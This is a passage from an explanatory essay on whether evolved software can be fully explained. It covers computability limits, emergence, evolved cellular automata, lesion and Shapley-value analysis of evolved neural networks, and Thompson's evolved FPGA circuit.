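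Hillis gives a reason for optimism elsewhere in the interview. He argues that nature, rather like an engineer, develops modules that affect each other only in limited ways, so one can change internally without disturbing the others. A program built this way could be explained in terms of causes and effects. But evolution does not always produce such modules, as the shared code for EQU shows.

If a program of a few dozen instructions has not been explained, it seems more reasonable to assume that nobody has tried hard enough than that no explanation exists. Every published explanation of code that had looked impossible to understand supports this, and the evidence against it is mainly one man's report that he could not find an explanation. For much longer programs, the distinction may matter less, because an explanation that would take an expert years to find is little help to someone who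 must decide now whether to use the program.

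## Do emergence and the limits of computation rule out full analysis?

A mathematical proof might show that some programs have no explanation. The best-known candidates are two theorems that limit what any general method can find out about programs. Researchers have also studied how much computation it takes to recognise organisms in a simulation, and philosophers have argued that the only way to predict some systems is to run them.

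### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, the checker, existed. Someone could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The second program runs forever if the checker's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When the second program is given its own text, the checker's answer is therefore wrong either way, so the checker cannot exist.

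Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost any question about what a program computes. No method can always tell whether a program's results have a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. EQU, the hardest of Avida's rewarded operations, shows why. Given any program P, a programmer can write a new program that runs P, throws away the result and then performs EQU on its own inputs. The new program performs EQU only if P stops. A method that could always tell whether a program performs EQU would therefore solve the halting problem.

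Both theorems concern languages that can express any computation, given unlimited memory. Avida's language qualifies in principle, because its processor could then simulate a Turing machine, Turing's model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. An Avida processor has two stacks. If these had no size limit, one could hold the tape to the left of the current position and the other the tape to the right. The processor would move along the tape by taking a symbol off one stack and putting it on the other.

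The stacks in the actual software are short, however, and every real digital organism has limited memory, so it can be in only a finite number of states. Unless something random intervenes, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, anyone can find out which by running it long enough, but that may take absurdly long. Tierra's soup alone holds about 300,000 bits, so it has 2<sup>300,000</sup> possible contents.

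A time limit makes the question practical to answer. Anyone can find out whether an organism copies itself within 10,000 steps by running it for that long. Researchers answered a question of this kind for all 209 billion Avida programs of eight instructions by running each one. However, a program that would have copied itself after the time limit counts as a failure.

The theorems also don't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program with no limit on how long it runs. The evolved binary search that Wolfson and colleagues simplified works for lists of any length. A sorting network has no loops, so it always stops. The theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, and practical checking tools get round this by sometimes returning "don't know". Some programs never stop, but a given set of axioms is too weak to prove it. An evolved program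 could be one of them, but none of the dissections described earlier ran into this problem.

The theorems apply equally to programs that people write. Programmers cope partly by choosing loops that can easily be seen to terminate, and evolution does not select loops for this. Hard cases may therefore be more common in evolved code, but that is a guess about evolution and does not follow from the theorems.

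### The cost of finding organisms in a simulation

Avida's software keeps a list of its organisms. Some other artificial-life systems contain only a field of changing symbols, and an observer has to decide which groups of symbols count as organisms. *Computational Complexity of Observing Evolution in Artificial-Life Forms* (Misra, 2018) estimates how much computation a program would need to make these decisions and establish that the organisms are evolving.

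Misra treats the state of a simulation at one moment as a collection of basic parts. Any subset of these parts may be an entity, the general term for a possible organism. The observer chooses which characteristics to measure and how to compare them. The observer also sets limits on how much an entity can change between moments and still count as the same one, and on how much a child can differ from its parent. A further rule determines when one entity counts as having caused another to appear. A program can use these choices to build family trees and check for reproduction, heredity and natural selection.

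The main hardness result, which Misra takes from an earlier paper, is that recognising entities by their structure is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody has a fast general method. In the worst case, every subset of a state's parts may be an entity. A state with n parts has 2<sup>n</sup> subsets, which is more than 10<sup>18</sup> for 60 parts.

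Most of Misra's other results are upper bounds, which show that a certain number of steps is always enough. Many of these bounds grow exponentially when entities can share parts. But an exponential upper bound does not prove that a task is hard, because someone may find a faster procedure. If entities cannot share parts, there are at most n of them at any moment, and once the observer has identified them, the bound for detecting reproduction grows only as a power of n.

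Particular systems can be much easier to analyse. Misra analyses Langton's loops, self-copying patterns that begin with 86 cells on a grid. Each loop is a separate connected group of cells, so the number of steps needed to find them all is proportional to the size of the grid. Confirming that they replicate takes at most about r<sup>4</sup>n<sup>5</sup> log n steps, where n is the number of cells in the grid and r is the number of moments in one replication cycle. Doubling the grid multiplies this limit by slightly more than 32, which is steep growth but far slower than exponential.

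Misra makes an exception for studies that start with separate, self-replicating programs, and gives Avida as an example. The hardness result therefore does not apply to the dissected organisms described in earlier sections. A related problem can still arise, as when Ray cut Tierra's ancestor into two organisms that could reproduce only together. The software counts them as two organisms, but someone could also count them as one organism in two pieces.

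More computing power would not settle this, because the answer depends on how the observer defines an entity. In *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems*, Misra (2009) gives the example of six short strings of 0s and 1s. An observer who counts each string as an entity finds six entities, while one who groups the strings by their first three digits finds three. Misra accepts that loose definitions can lead an observer to report evolution in a system that has none.

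### What weak emergence denies

In Misra's framework, the observer watches runs of the simulation rather than trying to predict the outcome from the rules alone. Misra connects this with weak emergence, which the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed as an "innocent" form of emergence. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau associates it with the sciences of complexity, including artificial life. Baker's *Emergence and Simulation* quotes one version of his definition, under which a system's large-scale state is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, "but only by simulation". Under strong emergence, by contrast, the large-scale state would not reduce to the small-scale facts at all.

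The usual illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on an endless grid is alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R-pentomino, grows chaotically for 1,103 steps and then settles down. People found that number by running the pattern, and nobody knows how to get it just by looking at the five cells.

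After the run, the 116 live cells form 25 familiar objects, such as stable blocks of four cells and "gliders" that move diagonally by one cell every four steps. The early history has to be simulated, but someone who has this short description of its result can predict the pattern a million steps later without simulating the steps in between.

Weak emergence therefore means that the outcome can't be predicted without simulating the system. Simulation requires the rules and the starting state, so the concept assumes access to both. It leaves open whether someone can explain the outcome afterwards. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, even attributes a kind of explanatory autonomy to weakly emergent phenomena, which roughly means that a large-scale account can explain something that a list of the small-scale steps does not.

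*Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes to Wilson (2013) the objection that weak emergence is only a fact about people's knowledge. If this is right, a state would stop being emergent once someone found a shorter way to compute it. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, offers a way to meet the objection by defining emergence as the incompressibility of a simulation process, which means that no shorter computation gives the same result. Whether a shorter computation exists does not depend on whether anyone has found it. Huneman also argues that the more usual definitions, which contrast the properties of wholes with those of their parts, would make many ordinary properties emergent.

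*Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds a second condition. A state that only a simulation can produce may still be a meaningless jumble, which few people would call emergent. The large-scale state must therefore also be compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing all its parts. This comes close to saying that an emergent state must have some explanation once it has appeared, although a short description of a pattern does not always explain how it arose.

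These disputes affect any attempt to settle the question of full analysis by appealing to emergence in general. *Computational Models of Emergent Properties* (2008) argues that computer models cannot settle the general metaphysics of emergence but may explain particular cases of it. If so, we can find out whether an evolved program has an explanation only by studying that program.

### Wolfram's irreducibility and his model of evolution

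Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, reached a similar idea through cellular automata. A cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, is a grid or row of cells that all change at once, each following the same rule based on the states of nearby cells. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its outcome with much less work than running it takes. He thinks this is common even among systems with very simple rules, though it is generally difficult to prove for a particular rule.

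*Setting the Demons Loose* argues that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability or emergence. One reason to agree is that irreducibility concerns the exact outcome, whereas an approximate prediction is often enough. Someone may be unable to predict which cells will be alive after a thousand steps but still know roughly how many will be.

Wolfram applied his approach to evolution in 2024. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a minimal model in which the genome is the rule of a cellular automaton and the organism is the pattern it produces from a single cell. In the first version, each cell has one of three colours, and the rule gives a cell's next colour for every combination of its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. The result is fixed for one of the 27 combinations, and each mutation changes the result for one of the other 26. Fitness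 is the number of steps before the pattern dies out. The model keeps a mutation if the pattern lasts at least as long as before but still eventually dies out.

Starting from a rule under which every pattern dies at once, this process produced patterns that lasted 51, 107, 162 and 723 steps. Many mutations made no difference when they occurred but allowed later ones to lengthen the pattern's life. In one evolved rule, the pattern used only 18 of the 26 entries. The other eight could have had any values, so 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, genomes produce the same organism. A researcher can work this out simply by recording which entries the pattern uses.

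Explaining why a pattern lasts as long as it does is harder. Wolfram also examined all of the roughly two billion rules in which cells have two colours and respond to two neighbours on each side. About 75 million give patterns that eventually die out, though none lasts exactly 300 steps. The pattern that lasts 151 steps looks as if someone might have designed it to do so. Another behaves apparently at random for 308 steps and then just happens to die.

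Wolfram concludes that the evolved patterns are complex because of "computational necessity". The search covered every rule of this type, and all those with very long lifetimes have elaborate patterns, so evolution could not have reached such lifetimes with simple ones. This explains well why evolution arrived at something complex, but not why one pattern lasts 308 steps rather than 307. That fact may have no explanation shorter than the run itself, as Hillis suspected of his sorting programs. The conclusion also applies only to rules of this size, and a rule with more colours might reach the same lifetime with a more orderly pattern.

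Looking random is weak evidence of irreducibility, as another of Wolfram's automata shows. In rule 18, which uses two states and one neighbour on each side, a cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 now and exactly one of its neighbours is 1. The pattern looks like noise, but Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das (1998) explain in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* that most of it consists of regions in which every other cell is 0 and the rest can be 0 or 1.

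In such a region the rule becomes much simpler. A cell between two 0s always becomes 0, whatever its own state. Each remaining cell is 0 and becomes 1 only if its neighbours differ. Repeating this gives a shortcut. After 1,024 steps, a cell in the region is 1 if the cells 1,024 places to its left and right differed at the start, and 0 if they were the same. The shortcut fails where two regions meet with their 0s out of step. These boundaries wander as if at random and vanish in pairs when they collide, so their behaviour is predictable only statistically.

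### Cellular automata that find the majority

Crutchfield and colleagues used the same method on cellular automata that had evolved to perform a task, which makes their work the best test of whether emergence prevents explanation. The automata are evolved software but not digital organisms, because they do not copy themselves. Each is a ring of 149 cells, and each cell is 0 or 1. The task is to turn all the cells to 1 within 298 steps if most of them start as 1, and to turn them all to 0 otherwise.

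An ordinary program would count the 1s, but each cell in the automaton reads only its own state and those of three neighbours on each side, and its only memory is its own state. The obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority state of those seven cells, classified none of 10,000 random starting rows correctly. It produces solid blocks of 0s and 1s that then stay in place. Mathematicians have proved that no rule of this general type works perfectly for rings of every size. Their proof covers infinitely many cases, so it also shows that some unbounded questions can be answered despite Rice's theorem.

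Seven cells can be in 128 combinations of states, so the genome has 128 bits, one for each combination. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible genomes. The researchers evolved populations of 100 genomes for 100 generations. In each generation, they tested the genomes on new starting rows, kept the best 20 and replaced the rest with recombined and mutated offspring of those 20. They did this 300 times and found three strategies. The scores in the table come from a harder test in which each starting cell was 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the majorities were narrow.

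| Strategy | Runs | Score of an example, 149 cells | Score of the same rule, 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer almost every time | 11 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Expands any sufficiently long block of one state | 280 | 65.6% | 50.4% |
| Compares the sizes of regions | 9 | 77.5% | 72.8% |

The second strategy works moderately well because a block of eight 0s, for example, is more likely to occur in a row that is mostly 0s. In longer rows, such blocks occur by chance anyway, so the strategy becomes useless. The third strategy works much better in longer rows.

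Crutchfield and colleagues had complete access to the best of these rules but write that the 128 bits in its table are too low-level to explain what it does. They compare reading the table to studying a calculator's square-root function by following the electrons in its circuits. No single entry compares the sizes of two regions, because the comparison results from many entries acting together over many steps. A record of every cell at every step is also too detailed, while a list of scores only shows how well the rule performs.

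### Regions, boundaries and particles

The useful description is at a level between the table and the scores. In typical runs, the row is disordered for about eight steps, then settles into regions of three kinds: all 0s, all 1s, or alternating 0s and 1s. The boundaries between regions either stay still or move at constant speeds, so the researchers call them particles. When two particles collide, they vanish or produce another particle. There are only six kinds of particle and six interactions, apart from rare three-particle collisions.

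Suppose a row has settled into one block of 85 1s and one block of 64 0s. Because the cells form a ring, the blocks meet in two places. Where 1s are on the left and 0s on the right, the boundary stays still. Where 0s are on the left and 1s on the right, an alternating region opens up, and its two edges move apart at one cell per step.

The left edge travels through the 0s and the right edge through the 1s, both towards the stationary boundary on the other side of the ring. The left edge arrives after 64 steps, when the right edge still has 21 cells to go. The block of 0s is now gone. The collision creates a new particle that moves right at three cells per step, with 1s spreading behind it. The right edge is 128 cells ahead and moves at one cell per step, so the new particle reaches it 64 steps later. Both then vanish, leaving every cell as 1.

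The rule therefore finds the larger block by eliminating the smaller one first, since the particles have less distance to close across it. This explanation is far shorter than a record of all the cells, and it also covers blocks of other sizes. The same explanation applies to a second evolved rule, which uses stripes instead of alternating cells. In that rule, the particles close the distance across a block of 1s at one cell per step, but across a block of 0s at only half a cell per step. With 85 1s and 64 0s, the 1s disappear first and the rule gives the wrong answer.

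The description also reveals mistakes in the better rule. Suppose a block of twenty 0s lies beside a block of thirty 1s in a longer row, with 1s beyond the 0s and 0s beyond the 1s. The particle speeds imply that a single boundary will replace the two blocks, with forty 1s on one side and ten 0s on the other. The 1s are still the local majority, as they should be, but their lead has grown from 10 cells to 30. An exaggerated lead in one place can outweigh a smaller but real deficit elsewhere. The researchers report that small blocks of the majority state sometimes become isolated and disappear, and that these errors are more frequent in longer rows.

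These terms also help explain how the rule evolved. The alternating regions first appeared in an ancestor from generation 8, where they were useless. When the researchers changed the two table entries that maintain them, the ancestor's score stayed at 50 per cent. By generation 17 the regions had become part of the size comparison, and the same kind of change cut the score from 59.5 to 54 per cent. In the next generation, a boundary that had been drifting at a third of a cell per step stopped moving, which made the race fair and raised the score to 69.1 per cent. The researchers' changes to the table were knockouts of a sort, but they knew which entries to change only because they had already identified the regions.

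### How well the particles predict performance

The researchers and Wim Hordijk tested this explanation with models that contained only particles. Each model started with a random arrangement of particles, in the proportions that the real rule produces once the row has settled. The model then moved the particles at their known speeds and applied the known results of collisions until no particles remained or time ran out.

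| Generation in which the rule arose | Actual score | Score predicted from particles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 13 | 51.3% | 52.4% |
| 17 | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| 18 | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| 33 | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| 64 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The predictions are impressive for models that ignore the individual cells. The largest error, for the rule from generation 18, arose because that rule sometimes produces a long-lasting kind of region that was not in the catalogue. The models also treat particles as having no width and collisions as instantaneous. The table compares only average scores, so a model could match the average while misjudging many individual rows if its errors in the two directions balanced.

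The models cannot predict performance from the 128 bits alone. To find how often each particle occurs, the researchers had to run the real rule through its disordered first steps. This fits Bedau's account, since part of the prediction still depends on simulation. But once the researchers had those frequencies, they no longer needed to simulate the cells, and they could explain why one rule did better than another.

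The disordered steps are also the main thing the particle description leaves out. In one failed run, fewer than half of the cells were 1 at the start, but when the row settled, the regions of 1s covered 65 cells and the regions of 0s only 44. The particle interactions then correctly produced the result for the larger total, which was the wrong answer for the starting row. The rule from generation 64 beats its ancestor from generation 33 mainly because it makes this kind of mistake less often when most cells are 0. The particle description shows where that last improvement took place, but explaining how it works would require examining the cells and the table.

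The catalogue for this rule was fairly easy to compile because its regions were visible to the eye. Other evolved rules may be harder to describe. Crutchfield and colleagues report that Juillé and Pollack later evolved a rule that scores about 86 per cent on 149 cells. Its regions are more complex, and in longer rows it seems to leave extra particles that never vanish, so the cells don't all reach the same state.

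## Are evolved neural networks easier to analyse than brains?

Evolved neural networks, which control many artificial organisms, rarely have structures as easy to see as the regions and particles in the majority-finding automata. A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, vary. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and the total determines its output.

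Researchers can read every weight in an evolved neural network and record every neuron at every moment. Biologists have come closest to this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, Hillis's example of a mapped nervous system that nobody could explain. In 2026 they can still explain only part of its behaviour. The map of its 302 neurons shows which ones touch, but not how strongly one affects another, and some chemical signals pass between neurons that have no direct connection. Researchers have no such gaps in their data on an evolved network, so it is a good test of how much complete access helps.

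### A network of fourteen neurons

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Randall Beer (2003) dissected a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The agent moves only left and right, and sees along seven rays. Each ray excites a sensory neuron, more strongly the closer the object is. The sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which connect to each other and to two motor neurons. When a neuron's inputs change, its state moves gradually towards a new value at a speed set by evolution.

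Beer ran 14 evolutionary experiments, seven of which produced agents that scored over 90 per cent. He analysed the best agent, which averaged 97 per cent on 10,000 random trials. The agent first moves until the object is directly above it, then scans back and forth, and finally either settles under the object or moves away.

Beer began with tests that a psychologist might give an animal. The agent avoided any object with a left or right corner, while the bottom corner made almost no difference, so it seemed to be judging width. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42. When Beer tried objects of other widths, the agent generally caught those narrower than 33 and avoided wider ones, but it also caught many that were about 40 wide. Swapping a circle for a diamond in mid-fall showed that the agent had no single moment of decision. Until very late in the fall, it could seem committed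 to a catch and then lose that commitment.

To explain these results, Beer needed access to the network. Sixteen numbers describe the whole system at any moment: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. Nobody can picture 16 dimensions, so he plotted a few of them at a time. The clearest plot combined the object's position with the output of one interneuron. Objects that started on the left and on the right formed two bundles of paths, which wound around each other as the agent scanned. With circles, the bundles crossed three times and then merged at the midline, which produced a catch. With wider objects the crossings came earlier, and at a width of about 40 the bundles merged at the third crossing instead.

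This suggested that even wider diamonds would be caught when the bundles merged at the second crossing, and still wider ones when they merged at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both effects, at the second crossing for widths of about 48 to 54 and at the first for widths from about 59.

To find out why the bundles moved as they did, he then calculated how the agent would eventually move if the object stayed still at each position. The resulting map had regions where the agent approaches the object, regions where it retreats, and a central region where it stops. Because the neurons respond slowly, the agent overshoots the middle and turns back, which produces the scanning. With a circle, the agent eventually loses momentum and stops in the central region. With a diamond, the regions of retreat are larger, so the agent moves away before it can settle.

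Finally, Beer traced the map to the neurons. He left one interneuron out of the analysis because it was almost always off, although removing it cut the score on circles from 95 to 89 per cent. He found that the last scan before a catch ends because one of the remaining interneurons inhibits another. He predicted that cutting this connection briefly, at exactly that point, would make the agent avoid circles, and it did.

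Beer achieved attribution, a fairly short explanation and several successful predictions. He argued that nobody could yet study an animal's brain, body and surroundings together in this way. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the work a "tour de force". But it was slow, even though the network had only 14 neurons. Beer presented parts of the analysis in 1996, and the full 35-page article appeared in 2003. The analysis covers only one agent. Beer and his colleagues had compared many evolved networks that control walking, but he had not done this for the catching task, so he could not say how much of the explanation would apply to other agents.

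### What single lesions miss

Beer's method relied on his skill in choosing what to plot. A more systematic approach is to remove, or "lesion", each part of a network and measure the damage, as researchers do with instructions in Avida. Neuroscientists have long drawn conclusions from brain injuries in the same way.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment on a microprocessor, which engineers had designed and fully understood. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled every transistor in a simulation of the chip, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for particular games. A neuroscientist might have concluded that these transistors were specialised for those games, but Jonas and Kording called that conclusion "grossly misleading", because a transistor performs a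 simple function that is not specific to any game. Although they had complete access to the chip and tested every transistor, the results did not reveal how it worked.

Single lesions also miss redundancy in neural networks, as they do in instruction genomes. In the early 2000s, researchers at Tel Aviv University and their colleagues developed methods that lesion several neurons at once. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* describes one that gives each neuron a contribution value, choosing the values that best predict the effect of multiple lesions. In tests on evolved agents, its predictions were significantly better than those based on single lesions.

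Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, based their method on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. To calculate it for a neuron, start with every neuron lesioned and restore them one at a time in some order. Note how much the score changes when the neuron in question is restored, then average this change over all possible orders. For a network of N neurons,

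φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/N!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) - v(P)]

where the sum covers all N! orders, P is the set of neurons restored before neuron i, and v is the network's score when only the neurons in brackets are working.

Suppose a network scores 100 if either of two neurons, A and B, is working, and 0 if neither is.

| Order of restoring | Change due to A | Change due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 100 | 0 |
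| B, then A | 0 | 100 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 |

Single lesions would give neither neuron any credit. The Shapley values divide it equally and add up to the full score of 100.

But the values would also be 50 each if the network needed both neurons, because restoring either one first would add nothing and then restoring the other would add 100. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can take the value of A and B as a pair and subtract the value each has when the other is lesioned. This gives 100 - 100 - 100 = -100 for the redundant neurons and 100 - 0 - 0 = 100 if both are necessary.

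### Shapley values in evolved controllers

Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006), in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, used the method on simulated agents that had to count. An agent could eat a piece of food only after standing still on it for an exact number of steps, from one to six. Its controller had ten neurons besides its sensory inputs, and the researchers tested all 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) combinations of lesions to them. Its 100 internal connections had 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, so the researchers tested only a sample of those. A lesioned neuron fired at random at its usual average rate instead of falling silent.

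The researchers used the Shapley values to measure how widely each network spread its work, on a scale from 0, where one neuron does everything, to 1, where all contribute equally. Networks that had to count for longer spread the work more widely. Networks with "spiking" neurons, which could carry over part of their voltage from one step to the next, concentrated the work in fewer neurons than networks whose neurons' output depended only on their current inputs. The spiking networks also evolved more easily. For a wait of four steps, 12 of 30 runs with spiking neurons succeeded, compared with 6 of 30 with the simpler kind.

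Evolution sometimes produces a network with an obvious place to start analysing it. In the foraging agents described in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, a single "command neuron" switched the whole network between very different modes of behaviour. Some animals have neurons with a similar role.

Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a network that was harder to analyse. Its 19 neurons played the arcade game *Space Invaders*, in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. The network played poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. Twelve neurons received a compressed picture of the game, and six others each represented an action.

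The most damaging single connection to remove ran from a neuron back to itself, yet removing the whole neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, did no harm. The neuron represented the action of doing nothing. One input neuron excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it.

| Connection removed | Effect on play |
|---|---|
| From the input neuron | Almost none |
| From the neuron to itself | The agent does nothing too often |
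| Both | Play returns to normal |

Neurologists have similarly seen a second brain injury reverse the effect of the first, in cats and later in people, but still do not fully understand why. Fakhar and Hilgetag could find the cause in their network because they had recorded the activity of every neuron.

The Shapley values, estimated from 1,000 random orders, correctly identified the connection from the input neuron as important, although single lesions had rated it as unimportant. The connection had a large negative value, which means that the network did better on average without it. A second measure seemed to support the single lesions, because the lesions that did the most damage also tended to change the correlations between neurons the most. This agreement would have given a researcher false confidence in the single-lesion results.

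A Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, but not what it does. To learn what the neurons did, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the activity of those they had picked out by Shapley value. Their explanation may also be incomplete. The do-nothing neuron ranked as the most important by Shapley value, which they attribute to its connection to itself. But removing the neuron also removes the activity that this connection restrains, so it is unclear why the neuron as a whole should matter so much.

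### Looking for information in a network

Lesions show that a neuron matters, but they do not show what its activity has to do with the outside world. The research groups of Chris Adami, one of Avida's creators, and Arend Hintze have used information theory to study this in evolved networks. They count a network as representing its surroundings if its internal states contain information about them that its sensors are not providing at the time. In symbols, this is

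R = I(E; M | S)

where E is the environment, M the network's internal state and S the current state of its sensors. R is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be large or small, and it has just moved out of view. If a neuron is still on for large objects and off for small ones, R is one bit. If the neuron only copies the sensors, R is zero, because the neuron adds no information beyond the state of the sensors.

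The groups found that evolved networks can spread information over many nodes, which can hide it completely from anyone who examines one neuron at a time. For example, neuron A might switch on and off at random, while neuron B does the same as A when the object is small and the opposite when it is large. Each neuron is on half the time whatever the object's size, so neither alone contains any information about size, but the two match only when the object is small. A researcher would have to examine them as a pair, and a larger network has an enormous number of possible groups of neurons to check.

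Beer was sceptical about looking for representations at all. He found no neuron in his agent that detected circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons represented an object's width, even though width determined what the agent did. He warned that the word "representation" would explain very little if it came to mean any internal state correlated with something outside the agent. Adami and Hintze's measure is stricter because it excludes whatever the sensors currently provide. But a network may contain information it never uses, so a researcher still has to change its internal states and see whether its behaviour changes.

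### The same ant in two forms

Part of the difficulty may come from how a neural network is written down. In *The Genesys System*, Jefferson, Collins and colleagues evolved simulated ants to follow a broken, winding trail of 89 squares within 200 steps. An ant could see only whether the square directly ahead was part of the trail. At each step it could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing.

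Some of the ants were neural networks, and others were finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table lists its next action and next state for each combination of state and input. These ants had up to 32 states and two possible inputs, so their tables had at most 64 lines.

Each neural network had five internal neurons that were either on or off, giving 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, possible patterns of activity. If each pattern is treated as a state, a table of 64 lines describes everything the network can do. The researchers wrote a program that converted any of their networks into such a table and could then merge states that did the same thing. The table describes the same behaviour as the network's 63 weights but is much easier to follow, because it shows an ant's next move on a single line, whereas finding the move from the weights means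 adding up many numbers.

The researchers examined two of the ants that had evolved as state machines. The best ant in the first, random generation scored 58 and took two steps to cross each square on straight sections. After 200 generations, an ant they called Joyner scored a perfect 89 in exactly 200 steps. It had only 13 states once they removed those it never used on the trail. They could see from its diagram that it turned left at one corner by turning right three times, and that it used the same three-state sequence for four different gaps and corners.

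They had also written a five-state machine by hand, and its method is easy to describe. It moves forward if it sees the trail, and otherwise turns right until it finds it. If it turns all the way round without finding the trail, it steps forward anyway. This ant could complete the trail, but it needed 314 steps. Joyner was faster because its states suited the quirks of this trail, so nobody can explain its success without also describing the trail. Its state diagram is readable, and anyone could predict its moves on another trail by following the arrows, but the explanation of how it succeeds is still longer than the one for the hand-written ant.

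The conversion also works only for small networks. Each additional on-off neuron doubles the number of possible states, so 10 neurons have 1,024 states and 50 have about 10<sup>15</sup>. Merging equivalent states may shrink the table a great deal but isn't guaranteed to. Beer's neurons have continuous states, so his network has no such table.

### Larger networks

Researchers have extended lesion analysis to larger networks by sampling. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) reports tests on evolved foraging agents with up to 100 neural elements. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues adapted the method for the much larger networks that generate text, images and speech. They map each unit's contribution to every part of the output, such as each pixel of an image, rather than to one overall score. This should help to separate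 units that support different parts of a task, but it doesn't explain how the units work together.

*Explaining the Neuroevolution of Fighting Creatures Through Virtual fMRI* (2023) borrows from brain imaging to look for cognitive abilities that nobody designed in simulated creatures whose bodies and neural networks evolve together. Neuroscientists use fMRI, which tracks blood flow to different parts of the brain, partly because they cannot record every neuron in a living person. Researchers can record every neuron in a simulated creature, so they presumably imitate a scanner because the complete record is too detailed to interpret.

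## What if an evolved system depends on its hardware or on flaws in its simulator?

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, evolved on a real chip. He could read every bit of its program, but its behaviour also depended on the chip's temperature, the circuit's position on the chip, and parts with no wires leading to the rest. In contrast, a researcher who records every neuron in a simulated creature can normally assume that the record contains everything inside the creature that affects its behaviour.

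### A circuit without a clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell computes and which of its four neighbours it exchanges signals with, so changing the bits changes the circuit. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, with 18 bits describing each cell, so the genome was 1,800 bits long.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Both tones were square waves, which switch abruptly between a high and a low voltage. The task is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip, and many people thought it was impossible. The tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, whereas a cell reacts within a few nanoseconds (millionths of a millisecond).

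Evolution began with 50 random genomes. Thompson's computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best genome passed unchanged into the next generation, and recombined and mutated offspring filled the other 49 places. Testing each circuit took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

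The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. Between then and around generation 4,100, when the last visible faults disappeared, the output included waveforms that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

They seemed absurd because the cells were not working as logic gates. A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output usually ends up fully high or fully low. Designers follow rules that give each gate time to settle, so they can describe the chip entirely in 1s and 0s. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the evolved circuit could use voltages between high and low and the exact timing of the changes.

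### Cells with no connection to the rest

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path. He then used a program that clamped the outputs of randomly chosen cells to a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and kept each clamp that did not lower the score. Moreno and colleagues later used much the same method, cumulative knockouts, on their multicellular organisms.

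The test missed some cells in the top-left corner because their effects were so small, although clamping them all at once clearly harmed the circuit. To check these cells, Thompson watched the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

Thirty-two cells turned out to matter, including some that the tracing had ruled out because no path led from them to the output. Clamping most of these caused only small faults, such as a short delay before the output changed. But one was essential, even though its own output went nowhere. Two signals between other cells passed through it. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields.

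The circuit's surroundings mattered too. He tested the same circuit under different conditions, with these results.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Chip heated to 43°C with a light bulb | Output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes drops to 0 volts |
| Chip cooled to 23.5°C by opening the windows | Output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumps to 5 volts |
| Circuit moved to another part of the same chip | Score falls by about 7% |
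| Circuit loaded onto another chip of the same model | Performance falls |

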